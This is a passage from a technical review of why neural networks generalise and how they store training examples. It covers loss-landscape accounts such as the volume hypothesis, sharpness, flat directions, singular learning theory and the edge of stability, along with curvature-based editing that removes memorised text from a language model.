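Truong then tried to predict the response from 15 measurements of each checkpoint's weights, activations and gradients. Within a run, these measurements helped predict which checkpoints would respond more strongly than that run's average, even after accounting for loss and the size of the weights. They were less useful for finding checkpoints in different runs that would respond alike. Adding them improved the matches by 16.1%, but 30% of control tests with partly shuffled measurements did at least as well. A measurement can track a network's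 progress within one run without identifying the equivalent point in another.

Truong measured the whole model's response on one small task, so the result doesn't show whether any single example's representation recovers. Researchers could use the same design to test this by disturbing one checkpoint several times, continuing training on different batches, and measuring whether the example's representation returns to the same relations with those of other examples each time.

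## Explanations from the shape of the loss landscape

When someone disturbs a network's weights and resumes training, how the weights then change depends on the slope and curvature of the loss around their new values. The landscape account tries to explain stability by this geometry alone. In its strongest version, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise take up so much more space than the rest that almost any method of fitting the data will reach one of them. Neither the path of training nor the order of the examples would then matter much.

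This idea, known as the volume hypothesis, is an argument about how many weight settings implement each solution. Suppose a network has 20 weights, each of which is either on or off. A simple rule needs five of them set correctly and works whatever the other 15 are, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 settings implement it. A lookup table that uses all 20 weights has only one setting. Even if 1,000 different lookup tables fit the training data, a random draw from all the settings that fit will pick the rule 97% of the time.

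Madhow and Wang proved a version of this for large networks with continuous weights, including when some labels are corrupted. A network drawn at random from those that fit the data can still be right about most new inputs, but it must also fit every corrupted label, so it has to contain information about those examples. The argument leaves out that information. To prove that enough such networks exist, Madhow and Wang add a circuit that produces a narrow spike at each corrupted example, though they don't expect a randomly drawn network to use that circuit. If a fixed fraction of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error is roughly that fraction times the network's width, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a width of 100, the bound is uninformative once more than about 1% of the labels are wrong.

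### Drawing weights at random

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, tested the hypothesis without gradient descent. They drew every weight at random between −1 and 1, and repeated the draw until the network classified all its training images correctly. They call this method guess and check.

Chiang and colleagues used LeNet, an early image classifier with more than 10,000 weights, to fit between 2 and 32 images from two classes. They showed that it could fit its training images perfectly and still get all 10,000 test images wrong. But the networks with guessed weights did much better than linear models, and about as well as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) to a similar loss.

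Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that SGD would do much better than guessing if the networks weren't matched to a similar loss, because guessing mostly finds networks with a higher loss. On larger training sets, they also tried two search methods that use no gradients, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as those trained with SGD. But they point out that this doesn't directly support the volume hypothesis, because such searches don't draw networks at random. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* similarly found that 13 training methods, including two that didn't follow the gradient, all generalised far better than a linear model.

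Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, argued that the close match came from poor starting weights. They used 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When SGD started from weights between −1 and 1, it averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images, compared with 82.8% for guessed networks. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Large starting weights produce large outputs, so the loss is low once every image is on the right side of the boundary. The gradients are then tiny and training practically stops. Guessing doesn't have this problem, because multiplying all the weights in a ReLU layer by the same positive number doesn't change which class gets the highest score.

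Peleg and Hein also started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted the training images, and SGD improved nearly all of them. Wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD, but extra width barely helped guessed networks. Extra depth hurt the guessed networks and either hurt or did not help the trained ones.

The effect of depth is less certain than that of width. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that guess and check gets worse with width but better with depth for matrix factorisation, a simple model whose weights are matrices multiplied together. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) also found that depth helped in a small network that had to separate points on a spiral.

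#### Larger training sets

Guessing weights at random becomes impractical as the training set grows, because very few random settings fit all the examples. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reached training sets of 600 images by estimating how many settings fit instead of searching for them at random. The networks had about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each restricted to +1 or −1.

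Their method, the Wang–Landau algorithm, flips a few weights at a time. It keeps a running estimate g of how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy, and accepts a move with probability

min(1, g(old combination) / g(new combination))

The algorithm therefore always accepts moves to rarer combinations. Each visit raises the estimate for that combination, which makes further visits less likely. Once the visits are spread evenly, the estimates are about right relative to each other, and the algorithm repeats the process with smaller adjustments. Some runs took more than 600 hours.

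For the smallest network on handwritten digits, the test accuracies were:

| Training images | Most common among fitting networks | SGD | Full-batch gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |

SGD's lead fell from 27.4 percentage points to 6.7. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training method matters most when data are scarce, and that volume explains more as the dataset grows. This would reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang, Zhang, Shang and Zhang, who found that typical networks that fit the training data often generalised as well as trained ones on larger datasets.

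However, a gap in percentage points has to shrink as both accuracies approach 100%. With 30 images, the random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent, and with 600 they made 2.2 times as many. On pictures of clothing, this ratio fell as the number of images grew. The evidence that random networks catch up with gradient descent is therefore mixed, and it comes from networks with an unusual kind of weight.

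Another approach is to estimate the volume around a trained network. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) reports that this volume is smaller for networks trained to generalise badly, as the hypothesis predicts. But the volume also shrinks during training, so training moves towards weights that a random draw would be less likely to produce.

All of these experiments measure accuracy on new data. Even if random draws matched SGD's accuracy exactly, the two methods might still produce networks that represent a given training image differently.

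### Sharpness and rescaled weights

A related explanation is that gradient descent ends in wide basins and that solutions there generalise better. Width is usually measured by sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. But sharpness can change even when the network's behaviour stays the same.

On example A, the four-weight network's sharpness was 13 at (1.5, 1) and 37 at (3, 0.5), and it would be about 900 at (15, 0.1), though the output for positive inputs is the same at all three settings. Any ReLU network without offsets can be rescaled in the same way, because multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the outputs unchanged. Sharpness alone therefore can't explain why one network generalises and another doesn't.

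Sharpness could still be informative for networks trained in the same way, because training doesn't rescale layers arbitrarily, and the noise in SGD can push them towards a balance, as Ziyin and colleagues showed. Comparisons of volume also need care, because the valley floor w₁v₁ = 1.5 is infinitely long. Madhow and Wang avoid infinite volumes by limiting the size of the weights.

Rescaling does not change the number of directions in which w₁ and v₁ can initially move without raising the loss, which is exactly one at all three settings.

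### Flat directions and lost information

Hebbar (2022), in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, links the number of flat directions to what a network does with its training examples. At a perfect fit, the gradient of each example's loss is zero, so he uses the gradient of the output instead. If gᵢ is this gradient for example i, a small change δ in the weights changes that output by about gᵢ · δ. With half the squared error, the loss rises by

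½ Σᵢ (gᵢ · δ)²

which is zero only if δ is at right angles to every gᵢ. It follows that

number of flat directions = number of weights − number of independent gradients

A network with three weights and two training examples is enough to show this. Let

h = max(0, ax),  y = wh + b

and suppose the inputs 1 and 2 both have the target 1. Here are two ways to fit them:

| Weights (a, w, b) | h for the two inputs | Output gradients | Flat directions |
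|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | 1 and 2 | (0, 1, 1) and (0, 2, 1) | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| (−1, 0, 1) | 0 and 0 | (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1) | 3 − 1 = 2 |

With a = 1, the hidden unit still distinguishes the inputs. We can change a freely, but changing w would alter the two outputs by different amounts, and no change in b could correct both. With a = −1, the unit is off for both inputs, so it no longer distinguishes them. The gradients coincide, and we can change both a and w without affecting either output.

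Hebbar suggests that solutions with more flat directions attract training from a larger part of weight space. If so, gradient descent would favour networks that discard the differences between training examples over networks that store each example.

The formula is sound under its assumptions, but the suggestion about training has little support. When Hebbar tested networks with about 20 weights and four examples, the number of flat directions was not a good predictor of which solution training would find. In later tests on very small datasets, training was less likely to reach a solution with extra flat directions when the network had more spare weights.

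Readers of the post pointed out other limits. The link to curvature depends on a loss like squared error and on a perfect fit. Gradients can also match because the data is redundant. Two identical training examples always have the same gradient, whether or not the network has discarded anything.

Independent gradients don't prove storage either. In the first row of the table, the gradients are independent, but the hidden unit has no effect on the output, which is 1 for every input. Independence means only that some small change in the weights would change the output for one example without changing the output for the other.

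### Basins and algorithms

The two solutions in the table also lie in one connected valley. Moving a from 1 to −1 while keeping w = 0 and b = 1 never raises the loss, although the hidden unit stops distinguishing the inputs along the way.

*Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms* (Samin, 2023) makes a broader objection of this kind, based on grokking. Neel Nanda and colleagues had examined the inside of a network trained on modular addition. They found that the parts that would carry out the general rule began to form almost at the start, while memorisation still determined nearly all of the output. The visible fall in the loss reflected better memorisation, but the same training steps were slowly building the general rule. Accuracy on new problems rose only when the general rule was accurate enough to take over from memorisation. This contradicts a common picture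 of grokking, in which a network first settles in a basin for memorisation, drifts along the bottom, and eventually reaches a basin for the general rule.

One reply to Samin defines a basin more strictly, as a region where every parameter setting implements the same algorithm. Each mixture of memorisation and rule then has its own basin, and the network passes through many of them during training. This makes basins match algorithms again, but only because the definition already refers to the algorithm, and nobody could find such basins from a plot of the loss. Another reader cited experiments in which networks connected by a straight low-loss path tended to generalise in similar ways, though curved low-loss paths can join networks that work differently.

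Samin isn't sure the result applies to large language models, which have far less spare capacity relative to their training data than the modular-addition network. But it means we can't tell from a low loss and good generalisation whether the parts that once memorised the training examples are still there.

### Singular learning theory

Counting flat directions is a crude measure. A loss of w⁴ has zero curvature at w = 0, so the count treats w as free, but the loss does rise if w moves far enough. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, replaces the count with a finer measure of degeneracy, meaning how freely the weights can change with little effect on the loss. It asks how fast the volume of good weights shrinks as we become stricter about the loss:

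volume of nearby weights with loss within ε of the minimum ∝ ε^λ

as ε approaches zero, leaving out logarithmic factors. (Here ε is a tolerance, not the learning rate.) The exponent λ is known as the learning coefficient or the real log canonical threshold, and a lower value means more degeneracy. Each ordinary curved direction adds ½ and each completely flat one adds 0, while w⁴ adds ¼. In the three-weight network, λ is therefore 1 when the hidden unit distinguishes the inputs and ½ when it doesn't. Making ε 100 times smaller shrinks the volume 100-fold in the first case but only 10-fold in the second.

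This is why Hoogland's *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* argues that generalisation is not just a question of broad basins. For an idealised Bayesian learner with n training examples, the theory says that the favoured region is roughly the one with the lowest value of

nL + λ ln n

where L is the average loss per example. Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.11 and λ = 5, and a more complicated one has L = 0.10 and λ = 20. The learner prefers the simple one until n reaches about 14,000, then switches. Learning should therefore happen in stages, with a sudden change from one kind of solution to another.

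Trained networks show some evidence of such stages. Lee and colleagues found that influence peaked as a network learned each new distinction, as a version of this theory predicts. The volume around networks also shrinks during training, which fits a move from more degenerate to less degenerate solutions.

But neither result rules out other explanations. The formula describes what happens as the number of examples grows, whereas a network in training usually makes more passes over the data or takes more steps, and its weights follow a single path. Zhang, Saxe and Latham's theory of saddles also predicts stages, and it does so directly from gradient descent. λ is a property of the loss on a whole dataset, so a change in λ doesn't show which examples' representations changed.

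### The edge of stability

In the landscape account, the shape of the loss surface is the cause and the training method is secondary. But the training method also helps determine the shape of the region where the network ends up, since the learning rate has a strong and well-documented effect on how sharp that region is.

For a single weight with curvature c, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − εc, where ε is the learning rate. If c is greater than 2/ε, this factor is below −1, so each step takes the weight across the minimum and leaves it further away. With a curvature of 20, a learning rate of 0.09 gives a factor of −0.8 and the weight settles, while 0.11 gives −1.2 and it diverges. At a learning rate of 0.1, the limit 2/ε is 20, so the four-weight network could settle on example A at (1.5, 1), where the sharpness is 13, but not at (3, 0.5), where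 it is 37.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that real networks typically reach this limit during training. While the sharpness is below 2/ε, training tends to increase it. In one image classifier trained with extremely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. With ordinary steps, it rises to about 2/ε and stays there. The loss then fluctuates from step to step but still falls over longer periods. When Cohen and colleagues lowered the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, the sharpness immediately began to rise and levelled off near the new limit of 300.

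These results are for full-batch gradient descent. With SGD, the sharpness doesn't level off at a fixed value, though the learning rate and batch size still strongly affect it. Cohen and colleagues don't claim that sharpness is related to generalisation. These results imply that a late checkpoint may be in a region that is stable only at its current learning rate.

#### Small groups of examples with opposing gradients

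In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) traced much of this behaviour to particular training examples. While training an image classifier, they recorded the loss on every image and picked out those whose loss had risen or fallen most in the latest step. These images fell into recognisable pairs of groups, such as planes against a blue sky and other things against a blue sky. A small change that made the network more likely to predict "plane" for images containing sky lowered the loss on the first group and raised it on the second by a similar amount.

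A simplified calculation shows how so few images can matter so much. Suppose 20 of 1,000 images have a sky background. Ten of them show planes and have target 1, and the other ten show other things and have target −1. The output for each of the 20 is 30θ, where θ is a weight and 30 is the strength of the sky feature. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradients at θ = 0 are −30 for each plane and 30 for each of the others, so they cancel. The curvature is 30² = 900 for each image whatever its target, so the curvatures add up. These 20 images, 2% of the data, therefore contribute 20 × 900 / 1,000 = 18 to the curvature of the average loss.

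If training strengthens the sky feature to 33, the curvature rises to about 21.8. That is over the limit of 20 for a learning rate of 0.1, so θ starts to swing back and forth. One step lowers the loss on the planes and raises it on the other sky images, and the next step does the reverse. The average loss may hardly change until the swings become large.

Rosenfeld and Risteski saw such swings in several kinds of image network and in language models. In the language models, one pair of opposing groups was passages where a colon came before "the" and passages where a colon came before a new line. They conjecture that opposing groups cause the edge of stability. They have good evidence that these examples swing when the overall loss spikes, and that their individual losses are much more sharply curved than those of random images. But their causal explanation is based on a simplified example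 and an analysis of a two-layer linear network. They sorted the images into groups by eye, which makes the size of the effect hard to judge.

This research connects the landscape to the training data, but mostly to features that several examples share. The network doesn't have a separate place for each plane. The groups and the order in which they appeared also varied with the architecture and training settings. Anyone following single examples should be aware that, at the edge of stability, the loss on an unusual example can differ greatly between two neighbouring steps, even if the overall loss looks steady.

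### Why memorised examples look flat on average

The loss on a memorised example is sharply curved too, because a small change to weights that only that passage uses can stop the model from reciting it correctly. But Merullo and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, observed that the loss averaged over many examples looks flat in those weight directions.

Suppose the loss on each of 1,000 memorised passages has a curvature of 100 in that passage's own direction and 0 in the other passages' directions. Averaged over all the passages, the curvature in each of these directions is 100/1,000 = 0.1. A shared direction with a curvature of 1 for every passage has an average curvature of 1. The shared direction is 100 times less curved than the memorised direction for a single passage, but ten times more curved for the dataset.

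#### Editing the weights

Calculating the curvature in every direction is impossible for a large model, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. For one weight matrix W, they ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model and recorded the activations entering the matrix and the gradients at its output. From each set of records they found the main directions: v₁, v₂ and so on for the activations, with strengths μ₁, μ₂, …, and u₁, u₂ and so on for the gradients, with strengths λ₁, λ₂, …. Any weight matrix is a sum of pieces, one for each pair of directions:

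W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ,  where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

The estimated curvature for each piece is λᵢμⱼ. The edit keeps the pieces with the highest curvature until they make up a chosen share of the total, and sets the rest to zero. If the strengths are 4 and 1 for the gradients and 3 and 1 for the activations, the four curvatures are 12, 4, 3 and 1. Their total is 20, so keeping 60% means keeping only the first piece.

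Merullo and colleagues applied this 60% threshold to matrices in three MLP layers of the language model OLMo-2 7B. They didn't need examples of memorised text to make the edit, though they used some to choose the layers. The edit reduced the share of a set of memorised training sequences that the model could continue exactly for 48 tokens from 99.9% to 3.4%. On memorised historical quotations, exact recall fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. A competing method, trained to erase particular sequences, left 60% of these quotations intact.

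The edit affected other abilities very unevenly:

| Type of task | Performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model followed the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether some arithmetic relies on memorised answers or needs precise circuits that few other tasks use. Among factual questions, the edit reduced accuracy most on rare relations. Accuracy on who heads a company fell by 78%, while accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, barely changed.

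Cleaner evidence comes from an image classifier that had learned wrong labels for 10% of its training images. After the edit, the classifier gave the learned wrong label to 3.5% of these images, down from 81.6%, and the true label to 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Before the edit, the network must have had the shared features needed to recognise most of the mislabelled images, with the memorised exceptions added to them.

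#### How specific the method is

A simpler edit raises doubts about how much of this depends on curvature. Merullo and colleagues also used singular value decomposition, which requires no data, to remove the weakest components of a weight matrix. In the 7B model, this left 3.0% of the training sequences and 17.5% of the quotations, and it damaged the prediction of ordinary text slightly less than the curvature method did. The curvature method did better on quotations in a smaller model and recovered more true labels in the image classifier, so it has an advantage in some cases but not all.

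The memorised text may not be gone, either. When the researchers varied the position of the prompts in the test, the average length of exact recall after the edit rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They expect further training could bring some memorised text back. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* also describes the method as heavy-handed.

Above all, the edit removes memorised text in bulk and, like the ablations by Eichin and colleagues, doesn't separate one passage's weights from another's. Curvature may be a poor guide to single examples in other models too. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that average curvature tracks how much an image generator has memorised overall, but the curvature for one training image poorly predicts how often the generator copies it.

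### Curvature as a sum over training examples

In one important case, the landscape and the training examples are two descriptions of the same thing. If a network fits its data perfectly under half the squared error, the matrix of curvatures is

H = Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ

with one term for each training example. The tangent kernel contains the dot products gᵢ · gⱼ of the same gradients. These two matrices always have the same non-zero eigenvalues. In the three-weight network with a = 1, the kernel for the two examples is

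| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Input 2 | 3 | 5 |

Its eigenvalues are about 6.85 and 0.15, which are also the curvatures in the two directions that aren't flat. The curvature and the examples' gradients determine each other here, so it makes no sense to ask which one explains the network's stability. The same is true of Merullo and colleagues' finding, because a weight trace specific to one passage would appear in the landscape as a direction that is sharp for that passage and flat for the rest.

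The accounts differ about what happens when an example is left out. If volume alone determined the result, removing any one image from a large training set should hardly matter. Feldman and Zhang's leave-out scores support this for roughly two thirds of ImageNet but not for the rest. A landscape explanation can cover the exceptions, because removing an example changes the landscape, but it then has to include that example's effect.

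They also differ on whether the training path matters. The strict volume account implies that training order should have no lasting effect, at least on what typical solutions have in common. The lasting differences between Mutlu's pairs of networks count against this, although the networks matched in accuracy. The landscape account can more easily explain drift along minimum-loss weights, because the weights can drift without changing what the network has stored.

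The accounts differ most clearly on recovery. With 1,000 memorised passages, as before, and a learning rate of 0.1, each full-batch step removes 10% of a shift in the weights along the shared direction, where the average curvature is 1. Half of the shift is gone after about seven steps. In the direction that only one passage uses, the average curvature is 0.1, and halving the shift takes about 69 steps. With a million passages, halving a shift in that direction would take about 69,000 steps.

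On the landscape account, if training resumes without that passage, the curvature in its direction disappears, nothing corrects the shift, and the trace stays damaged. If a stored example were itself an attractor in the weights, much as the photographs are attractors in Radhakrishnan and colleagues' autoencoders, its trace should return even without further exposure. *Hubble*'s results fit the landscape account better, since recall of the inserted passages declined once they stopped appearing in the data. However, those models were not deliberately disturbed, and other text may have overwritten the passages.
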